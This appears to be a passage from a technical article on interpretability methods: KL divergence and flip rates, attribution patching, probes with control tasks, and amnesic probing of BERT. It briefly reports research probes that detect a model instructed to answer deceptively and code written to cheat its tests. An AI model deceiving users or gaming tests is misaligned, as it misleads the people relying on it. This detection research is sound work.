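where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average weighted by the original probabilities. For small shifts, the first term is approximately $\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$. The averages cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

The divergence is about half the variance of the logit shift. If two words have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and the gap between their logits shifts by $s$, the variance is $p(1-p)s^2$, which is largest when the words are equally likely. In the near-tie at the start, $s=0.08$, so the divergence is about 0.0008, as before. Doubling a small disturbance doubles every logit shift and quadruples the divergence.

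This has an awkward consequence for researchers who want to screen many components. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how strongly the readout responds to a small change in each activation. For a component whose activation would change from $c$ to $\tilde c$, the estimated effect on the readout $R$ is

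$$\hat E=(\tilde c-c)\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial c}$$

If $R$ is the divergence from the unaltered model, the estimate is zero for every component, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed and the slope at a smooth minimum is zero. The half-variance formula gives the same result: applying a fraction $t$ of the intervention produces a divergence of about $\tfrac12t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta)$, whose slope at $t=0$ is zero no matter how large the full effect would be.

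Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided the problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* by using task-specific scores, such as logit differences. This solution doesn't work for a function with no output, but there are other solutions.

The most direct method is to run the ablations, which Elimadi did for the 100 features with the highest attributions on each task. On the John and Mary task, Elimadi first ablated features only at the last token, where 98 of the 100 were never active. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so its zero divergence there doesn't measure its importance at other positions. Elimadi then ablated each feature at the relevant positions where it was active.

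Hanna and colleagues instead calculate gradients at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. They convert both inputs into the vectors that the model uses for tokens, here $e'$ and $e$, and blend them:

$$\hat E=(\tilde c-c)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial R\!\left(e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')\right)}{\partial c}$$

At $k=m$ the blend is the clean input, and the gradient of the divergence is zero. At the other points the output differs from the clean output, so the gradient generally isn't zero. With a single step the estimate would be zero again, but five steps were enough in the experiments. This method, integrated gradients, needs several backward passes instead of one.

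*Beyond Patching* (2026) gives another reason to use KL divergence here. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit, a set of components that should reproduce the model's behaviour, by how closely its outputs match the full model's. Selecting components by KL divergence optimises for that measure directly. However, a good final score is then less independent evidence, and it still doesn't identify any component's function.

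The pattern of path-based attributions can be informative regardless of their size. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters and then asked the models to report the preferences behind those choices. They gradually switched on the weights added in training and attributed the change in predictions to different parts of those weights. The attribution patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported their preferences accurately and 0.08 in models that reported them inaccurately. Comparing the patterns for the two tasks provides evidence that a total effect would not.

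A third approach includes the curvature of the readout, which is where the effect on KL divergence first appears. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the usual estimate:

$$\hat E_2=\nabla R\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $\delta=\tilde c-c$, and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes. They developed the correction for readouts such as logit differences, where it improves an estimate that is already roughly right. For KL divergence the first term is zero, so the second would be the whole estimate. Their method for saving computation corrects only components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order one. For KL divergence that would be every component, so the method would save nothing. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while ablating one component takes a single forward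 pass, so running the ablation may take less computation.

### From divergence to flips

Most of the evidence on how KL divergence relates to flips comes from model compression, where engineers want a smaller copy to behave like the original. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting both measures. On MMLU, the two had a rank correlation of 0.981, so compressed copies with larger divergences almost always had more flips. A rank correlation does not show how many flips to expect from a given divergence, or whether that number would be the same for another model or text.

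Felicio addressed those questions with 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included rounding the weights to fewer bits, pruning, deleting layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded the KL divergence and the share of positions where the top token changed.

For a given model and type of text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the divergence:

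$$F\approx\kappa\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The half-variance formula explains why flips grow roughly with the square root of the divergence. Doubling a small disturbance doubles the change in every margin, so about twice as many predictions have margins small enough to flip, while the divergence quadruples. All nine kinds of alteration followed the same curve to within 5.5% on average. The square-root relationship held up to about 0.25 nats, above which it increasingly underestimated flips.

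The coefficient $\kappa$ varied much more, from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text. An average divergence of 0.01 nats would therefore correspond to a flip rate of 1.3% at the lowest $\kappa$ and 5.7% at the highest.

Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the mean divergence is 0.01 nats. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, many predictions have moved a little and several may flip. If one token has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, at most one can flip. Felicio captures the difference with the factor

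$$J=\frac{\frac1T\sum_t\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t\mathrm{KL}_t}}$$

$J$ is 1 when the divergence is spread evenly across tokens and 0.1 when a single token in 100 has all of it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most tokens are almost certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so $J$ was 0.38, compared with 0.75 on ordinary encyclopedia text. Differences in $J$ accounted for 70% of the variation in how divergence converted to flips.

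Total variation avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. It is 0.02 for the near-tie and 0.35 for the confident prediction, so its size alone doesn't show whether an individual prediction flipped. But Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. That gap is 0.90 for the confident prediction, so no change with a total variation below 0.45 could have flipped it.

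Total variation, averaged over a text, was close to the flip rate without any fitted constant. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the altered copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29.

A simplified case shows how the ratio of flip rate to average total variation can be near 1. Suppose only two tokens have appreciable probability at each position, and call the gap between their logits the margin. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions per logit of margin, constant near zero. A disturbance shifts every margin by a small amount $s$, equally often in either direction. A prediction flips if its margin is below $s$ and the shift favors the other token, so the flip rate is $\rho s/2$. At margin $g$, the shift changes the top token's probability $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$ by about $s\,p(1-p)$. The integral of $p(1-p)$ over all positive margins is $\tfrac12$, so the average total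 variation is also $\rho s/2$.

Real models differ from this case because small margins are more common than larger ones, which raises the ratio, and because tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. The two effects largely offset each other in Felicio's data.

The practical difference appears when someone compares results from different texts. Felicio took pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the lower value to the copy with more flips:

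| Comparison | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text type | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text types | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Across models and text types | 10.8% | 1.3% |

If ablations behave like compression, KL divergence should therefore usually agree with flips on how heads rank within one model and one set of prompts. KL divergence is less reliable for comparisons across texts, such as comparing a head's effect on ambiguous words with its effect on matched words. Total variation is also worth reporting for those comparisons, although it still depends on the model's confidence and identifies the function no better than KL divergence does.

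Felicio also tested the results on computer code, which the original analysis had not used. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight models tested, but the different kinds of compression no longer shared one KL curve. In models outside the original set, the ratio on code sometimes fell below 1, with a median of 0.91 for one model.

### Why ablating a component may be different

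These regularities depend on the kind of disturbance. Compression slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the combined effect on the logits resembles random noise. Felicio found that the margin fell in 50.4% of small-margin predictions and rose in the rest. Of the nine alterations, deleting whole layers is the closest to ablating a component. It was also the only one that clearly departed from the common KL curve, producing about 5% fewer flips than the curve predicts. Felicio expects other alterations to depart from the curve if they don't shift logits the way noise does.

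The "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small raise the logit of the correct name, so ablating one should push mostly against the leading token. In the simplified two-token case, if every shift goes against the leader, the flip rate doubles to $\rho s$ while total variation stays at $\rho s/2$, so the ratio of flips to total variation is 2. If every shift favours the leader, total variation is the same but nothing flips, so the ratio is 0. The divergence can also be unusually concentrated in a few predictions. A head that acts only after an ambiguous word may change only one prediction in 50, which gives a low $J$ and few flips for its average divergence.

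A coefficient from compression is not a sound way to convert a head's KL divergence into a flip rate. A researcher can run the ablated model once over the text, compare its outputs with the original's, and report the flips, the KL divergence and the total variation. If ablating random heads on the same text gives a ratio of flips to total variation near 1, a ratio near 2 for the proposed head suggests that it supported the model's top choices. A ratio near 0 suggests that it worked against them, or that it raised or lowered the leading candidates together.

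## Can a probe stand in for the missing output?

A probe can supply a label that the model never outputs, such as a word's part of speech, and a researcher can then check whether an intervention changes that label. Flip rates and KL divergence, by contrast, do not show which function an intervention disturbed.

### How researchers train a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They ran hand-labelled sentences through ELMo and stored the vector $h$ for each word. Their linear probe then computes a probability for each of 45 tags:

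$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct tags get high probabilities, while ELMo's weights stay fixed. The probe got 97.2% of tags right on sentences held back from training. For a yes-or-no property, $A$ becomes a single vector $w$ and the probe's logit is $w\cdot h+b$, so the probe measures how far the activations lie along one direction.

The classic objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by working out which word it has been given and memorising that word's usual tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only learn such labels word by word. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task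 and accuracy on the control task selectivity:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate, but the large one can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy says little about ELMo.

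Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns more generally that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network is therefore a useful second control.

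Low selectivity on a control task may partly reflect information in the activations, as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. The control labels depend only on the word, and activations usually carry the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. It tests a method based on prompts and reports 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech.

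The control also has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5.

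### Choosing a component and measuring an effect

Researchers use probes in experiments for two purposes. One is to choose what to test. A researcher trains a probe at every layer, intervenes on the layer or direction where the probe works best, and measures the effect with some other readout. Here the researcher uses the probe only to find a candidate, which can be a poor one.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probes for depth were most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30.2 percentage points. In a smaller network, probes reached 100% at two adjacent layers. Ablation removed 12% to 14% of the network's above-chance accuracy at one of those layers and none at the other, so the measured effect depended on an arbitrary choice between tied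 layers.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves an identity that helps explain such mismatches. Part of the gap between the effect a probe implies and an intervention's actual effect arises because the intervention doesn't move activations in the direction in which they naturally vary with the property. Another part arises when the size of the change varies between prompts and is related to how sensitive the model is on each one. This can happen when ablating a rarely active feature, but not when adding a fixed steering vector.

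The other purpose is to measure the effect of an intervention. The researcher intervenes on a different part of the network and uses the probe's output as the readout $R$. This is the use that could replace a missing output.

### A probe for "I know the answer"

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a probe this way to study how language models represent whether they know an answer. A model answering a question doesn't normally output its chance of being right. Its token probabilities are a poor substitute because they mix uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording.

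Teplica and colleagues had a model answer each question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained the probe to predict that share from the last layer's activations at the final token of the question. They used 2,048 to 8,192 questions per task and held back a fifth of them for the experiments.

The researchers then kept the probe fixed and intervened on the model. One of their methods was causal tracing, a form of patching. The clean run used questions such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" The corrupted run replaced the input vectors for the subject ("Google Street View") with zeros, and the last run restored the clean activation at one location.

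In each run they recorded the probe's output $p$ and the probability $m$ that the model gave to the first token of the correct answer. If the same parts of the model produce the answer and the information about whether it is known, restoring a location should recover the same share of both:

$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

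Suppose corruption lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.2 and $m$ from 0.9 to 0.1. If restoring one location raises $p$ to 0.5, it has recovered 75% of the loss, and the formula predicts that $m$ will rise to 0.7.

Across eight models, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$ in most cases. It beat a comparison with shuffled locations at the 5% significance level in 403 of 414 tests. In one exception, where the answer appeared in the question, as "Google" does above, restoring that token raised the probe's output but made the correct answer even less likely than in the corrupted run. The probe therefore didn't simply track the answer's probability.

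Teplica and colleagues also ablated whole attention and MLP layers by setting their outputs to zero. They predicted that accuracy would fall by the absolute change in the probe's output, ignoring the sign because severe damage can raise the probe's output but rarely improves the answers. Their predictions were better than those made with the layers shuffled in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The fit was modest, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33. In a few combinations $R^2$ was negative, which means that predicting the average accuracy every time would have worked better.

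These results are evidence that the parts that affect accuracy largely overlap with the parts that affect the probe. They are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because a single layer can contain many separate mechanisms. A layer may also affect both accuracy and the probe because the model needs it for everything. Teplica and colleagues note that zeroing an early or late MLP layer can leave a model unable to write coherent text.

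For Llama 2 13B on one set of school science questions, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on known and unknown questions) was 50.1%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. Yet $R^2$ for the ablations was 0.84, one of the best fits. A second probe for an unrelated property, such as the question's topic, would help interpret this result. If both probes respond to the same layers, the first has probably detected general damage.

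### A reference vector instead of a classifier

An internal readout doesn't have to be a trained classifier. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, wanted to find the parts of a model that make it follow instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters. Such an instruction affects the whole reply, so no single token shows whether the model has registered it. They built a reference vector from an instruction-tuned model's activations $z$ at one layer and position, averaging the difference between $N$ prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it:

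$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z(x_i^{\text{with}})-z(x_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

The readout is the similarity between $v$ and a model's activation at that point. Sun and colleagues took the base model, which has the same architecture but no instruction tuning, and copied in the tuned model's weights for one attention head or neuron. The component's score is the share of the similarity gap between the base and tuned models that the copied weights close.

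Before using the vector as a score, they validated it by adding it to the base model's activations at different layers and measuring how much of the tuned model's advantage in following the instruction returned. This recovery was highest in the middle-to-late layers, and they placed the readout at the best layer for each task. These tests showed that the vector affects behaviour, which an accurate probe need not do. But only six tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, gave vectors strong enough to use. The method may work less well on instructions that the model represents less uniformly.

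This score also avoids the zero gradients that make KL divergence awkward for screening components. In a 3-billion-parameter model, testing every neuron by copying its weights took about 25 hours, while a gradient estimate took 6 seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons. In a 13-billion-parameter model, copying took about 20 days and the estimate took 28 seconds, but the overlap fell to 49%.

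Changing a component after the reference layer cannot affect the activations already computed at that layer, so for these components Sun and colleagues instead measured the KL divergence from the tuned model's output.

### Why the readout must lie downstream

A probe is also uninformative if the intervention takes place in the same activations that it reads. Suppose a researcher trains a probe with direction $w$ and then ablates that direction at the same layer:

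$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{|w|^2}\,w$$

Applying the same probe to the result gives

$$w\cdot h'=w\cdot h-\frac{(w\cdot h)(w\cdot w)}{|w|^2}=0$$

For example, if $w=(2,1)$ and $h=(3,1)$, then $w\cdot h=7$ and $|w|^2=5$. The altered activation is $(0.2,-0.4)$, and its product with $w$ is $0.4-0.4=0$. The probe now gives the same output for every input, so its accuracy falls to that of a constant guess. This would happen however much or little the model used the direction, because the calculation doesn't involve any later part of the model.

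Removing learned features has a similar effect. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, ablating a set $S$ of features changes the probe's logit by exactly

$$-\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

A researcher who chooses active features because their directions align with $w$ has therefore chosen features that will move the probe.

Placing the probe at a later layer allows the model to respond. Suppose an intervention adds $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $L$, and a probe with direction $w_K$ reads it at layer $K$. With $a$ and $m$ again standing for each layer's attention and MLP outputs, the probe's logit changes by

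$$w_K\cdot\delta+\sum_{l=L+1}^{K}w_K\cdot(\Delta a^l+\Delta m^l)$$

The sum measures how the layers in between respond, and it is empty when $K=L$. The term before it, $w_K\cdot\delta$, is the part of the intervention that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. If the probes at both layers use similar directions, this term can produce a large effect even when the layers in between do not respond to the change. A researcher can calculate it and report it separately.

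*From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses a design of this kind to study how an image model represents distance. For 20 pairs of images with strongly contrasting depth, it takes one image's activations at a given layer and replaces only the part along the depth probe's direction with the corresponding part from the other image. It then reads depth probes at that layer and at later ones. The shift at the edited layer follows from the arithmetic, but whether the shift fades or grows at later layers depends on how the model processes the change.

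The probe must also read the same kind of activation after the intervention as it did in training. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the software returns each block's output separately from the residual stream that entered the block. Jiang found that using this incoming stream in place of the outgoing one gives a vector that differs from the true one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A probe trained on one stream and applied to the other would partly measure this difference.

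Probes for several properties can also help show how specific an intervention is. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines an intervention's reliability as the harmonic mean of its completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity here means how little it changes other properties. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

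### Freezing or retraining the probe

After an intervention, a researcher can apply the original probe or train a new one on the altered activations. The original probe measures the same quantity before and after the intervention. A new probe may reach the same accuracy by using a different cue, such as word identity. Like the original probe, the model's later layers stay fixed, so a change that makes the probe fail may disrupt them too, although they may not use the same direction as the probe.

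A frozen probe can fail even when the information is intact. Suppose an intervention shifts all activations by the same vector and so lowers every probe logit by 3. A positive case with a logit of 2 falls to −1, and a negative case falls from −2 to −5. The probe now classifies both as negative, although they are as far apart as before. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Refitting the probe's threshold while keeping its direction would also show that the information remains.

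Showing that the information is gone requires training a new probe after the ablation. In a simple example from Jiang, a model stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first number, ablating its direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. Jiang found the same pattern in trained networks. In a small transformer, a new probe for bracket depth was as accurate after the ablation as the old one had been before it (100%). In a small Mamba model, the old probe for whether a string has an odd number of ones was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a new one was 98.8% accurate after it. Methods such as amnesic probing therefore keep removing directions until new probes also fail.

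Running both probes helps to distinguish these cases:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The property is no longer readable there by a probe of this type |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same | The property is still readable, in another form or through another cue |
| Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same | The intervention did not affect what the probe reads |

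The retrained probe needs its own held-out data and control task. For example, if a part-of-speech probe and a control probe both lose accuracy after an intervention, the intervention may have removed information about word identity rather than about parts of speech in particular.

### A truth probe and the answers it should affect

Whether a probe can read a property is a separate question from whether the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". At layer 20, a probe direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

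They then split the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$. The other used the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. That was far above chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature for lists of 100, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were not among those that the answer was most sensitive to.

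Next, Tiwari and colleagues ablated three groups of equal size: features high in both rankings (shared), features high only in the probe's ranking (probe-only) and random features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Every altered answer was still "True" or "False", so malformed replies did not inflate the counts. When they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the order was the same but the gap was smaller: 12.2% for shared, 8.5% for probe-only and 1.0% for random features.

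The probe's readout showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 24% when Tiwari and colleagues ablated probe-only features and by 5% when they ablated shared ones. They describe the probe-only features as readouts with little effect on behaviour. But they had chosen those features for their alignment with the probe, and the probe and the ablation were both at layer 20, so the size of the shift follows from the sum in the previous derivation. The evidence about what the model does with the features comes from its answers, not from this shift.

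A comparison of several groups of 16 features, averaged over five samples of the data, makes the relationship clearer:

| Ablated features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

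The features in the top group of the table were selected by how strongly they were active as well as how well they aligned with the probe. A feature can align closely with $w$ and still contribute nothing because it is almost never active. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, the probe was a better guide to behaviour than either of the original rankings. Ablating the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction mattered, but the probe's weights alone are a poor basis for judging features.

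The experiment doesn't establish that the shared features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the truth signal that the probe reads, but features that simply favour the word "True" could produce the same flips. Repeating the test with other answer words, such as "correct" and "incorrect" or two arbitrary letters, would help distinguish these explanations.

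Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more of the shared features, starting with the most important. The flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then unexpectedly fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. Ablating the full set gave a lower flip rate than ablating just the top 16. Researchers therefore need to test several set sizes to see whether effects add up or cancel.

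The choice of probe adds further uncertainty, because probes that make nearly the same predictions can give the most weight to very different features. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes for the same setting, all with at least 98% training accuracy. They compared each probe's 30 most heavily weighted features with those of a probe whose weights were unrestricted. As they varied how strongly training limited the size of the weights, the overlap (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) fell from 0.62 to 0.07.

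Finally, the learned features may omit most of the signal a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same approach on a probe that detects code written to cheat its tests. The features preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Ablating 50 of them changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications when the probe ran on activations rebuilt from the features, but only 2.1% when it ran on the model's real activations.

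### When only the probe changes its verdict

The word "flip" can leave it unclear whether the model's answer changed or the probe's prediction did. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a market-data service, at its next step. The probe used learned features from activations just before the step. It was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B.

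To test which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the most important ones to zero and ran the probe again. With ten features removed, the probe's prediction changed on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, and its estimated probability that a tool was needed changed by 0.431 on average. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed 1 of 10 predictions and shifted the probability by 0.146. Removing random features had negligible effects. The difference suggests that the GPT-OSS probe depends on fewer features, although with only ten steps, 4 changed predictions are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

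The language model did not run again in this test, so the agent's action could not have changed. If the probe's logit is $w\cdot z+b$, where $z$ lists the feature activations, setting $z_i$ to zero subtracts $w_iz_i$ from the logit. The test explains the probe's output, which can help someone audit an alarm. Tatsat and Shater state that it does not show what causes the agent's decision. The 40% flip rate is therefore not comparable with the 27% in the truth-probe study, which counted changes in the model's own answers.

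Their monitoring results also show how far a probe's output can differ from an agent's action. In a replay of held-out tasks, the GPT-OSS agent failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe indicated that a tool was needed on about 258 of those 343 missed steps. To find out whether the features influence the decision, a researcher would have to ablate them while the agent runs and count how often it then calls a tool.

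## Does erasing the information show that the model uses it?

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and letting the rest of the model run. If the model doesn't use the property, its predictions should hardly change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), and later studies have corrected both their method and some of their results.

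### Amnesic probing step by step

BERT's last layer represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property of the word from this vector, such as its part of speech, and projected out every direction that the classifier reads. Other directions often carry part of the same information, as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) note in *Null It Out*, so the researchers trained another classifier on the projected vectors, removed its directions too, and continued until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. After $k$ rounds the vector $h$ has become

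$$h'=P_k\cdots P_2P_1h,\qquad P_i=I-W_i^{+}W_i$$

Here $W_i$ contains the weights of classifier $i$, $W_i^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, and multiplying by $P_i$ removes everything that affects classifier $i$'s output. The method is called iterative null-space projection (INLP).

They then passed $h'$ to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy and the KL divergence between its new and original predictions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time. In another version, they hid the word, and accuracy was 57%.

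Removing hundreds of directions could harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a matched control.

Another control restores the erased property by attaching a short vector encoding the correct label to each erased vector and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss; otherwise, the erasure removed something else as well. Attaching labels to intact vectors and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery means reaching about 97% or 98%, not the original 94%. Retraining might also repair damage unrelated to the label, and repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much.

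### What the BERT results support

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Fine part-of-speech tags make distinctions that coarse ones don't, such as singular and plural nouns. These are the results when BERT could see the words:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy: erased | Word accuracy: random | Word accuracy: label returned | KL: erased | KL: random |
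|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
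| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The coarse part-of-speech result is the most convincing. Erasing the part-of-speech directions changed the predictions far more than removing random ones did, so the prediction layer depends much more on these directions than on random ones. Returning the label restored accuracy, so the missing label could account for the loss.

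The errors are also consistent with BERT using the erased information, and general damage would not obviously produce them. In the hidden-word version, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" changed to "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

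A probe can detect a property even when erasing it has no measurable effect on the model's predictions. For example, a probe finds phrase boundaries in BERT with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing the most common label, but erasing them left the predictions almost unchanged when the word was visible. This is good evidence that BERT's last step doesn't need them in a linear form in that case. The result doesn't hold when the word is hidden, where erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal.

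For dependency labels, the small gap between the erasure and its control is nearly uninformative because both destroy almost everything in the vector. The divergences of 8.53 and 8.11 are both close to what BERT produces when the vector contains nothing. A later replication removed 779 random directions, enough to wipe out all 768 dimensions, and measured a divergence of 8.98. In the hidden-word version, removing 820 directions gave identical results in the two conditions, with 4.67% accuracy and a divergence of 7.77.

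Elazar and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with importance across the six properties and found a rank correlation of about 0.09 (p = 0.871). This is limited evidence because, with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The erasures also removed from 22 to 738 directions, so their effects are not on a common scale, as the researchers acknowledge. The phrase-boundary rows are better evidence than the correlation against inferring use from readability.

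### Erasing with fewer directions

INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's direction usually differs from the direction between the two class means. Let $w=\mu_+-\mu_-$ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Projecting out a classifier direction $c$ removes only the part of $w$ that lies along $c$. If $w=(2,1)$ and $c=(1,0)$, the remaining difference is $(0,1)$, which the next classifier can use. One projection removes the whole difference only if $c$ is parallel to $w$.

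Mean projection therefore uses $w$ itself. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors with one mean projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. INLP also changed the vectors in other ways, some of which looked like improvements on standard tests. Adding random projections after the mean projection reproduced those improvements, so they probably had little to do with gender.

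Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why means are the right target. No linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. They also derived the smallest edit that achieves this, measured by average squared change:

$$h'=h-S^{+}QS\,(h-\mu)$$

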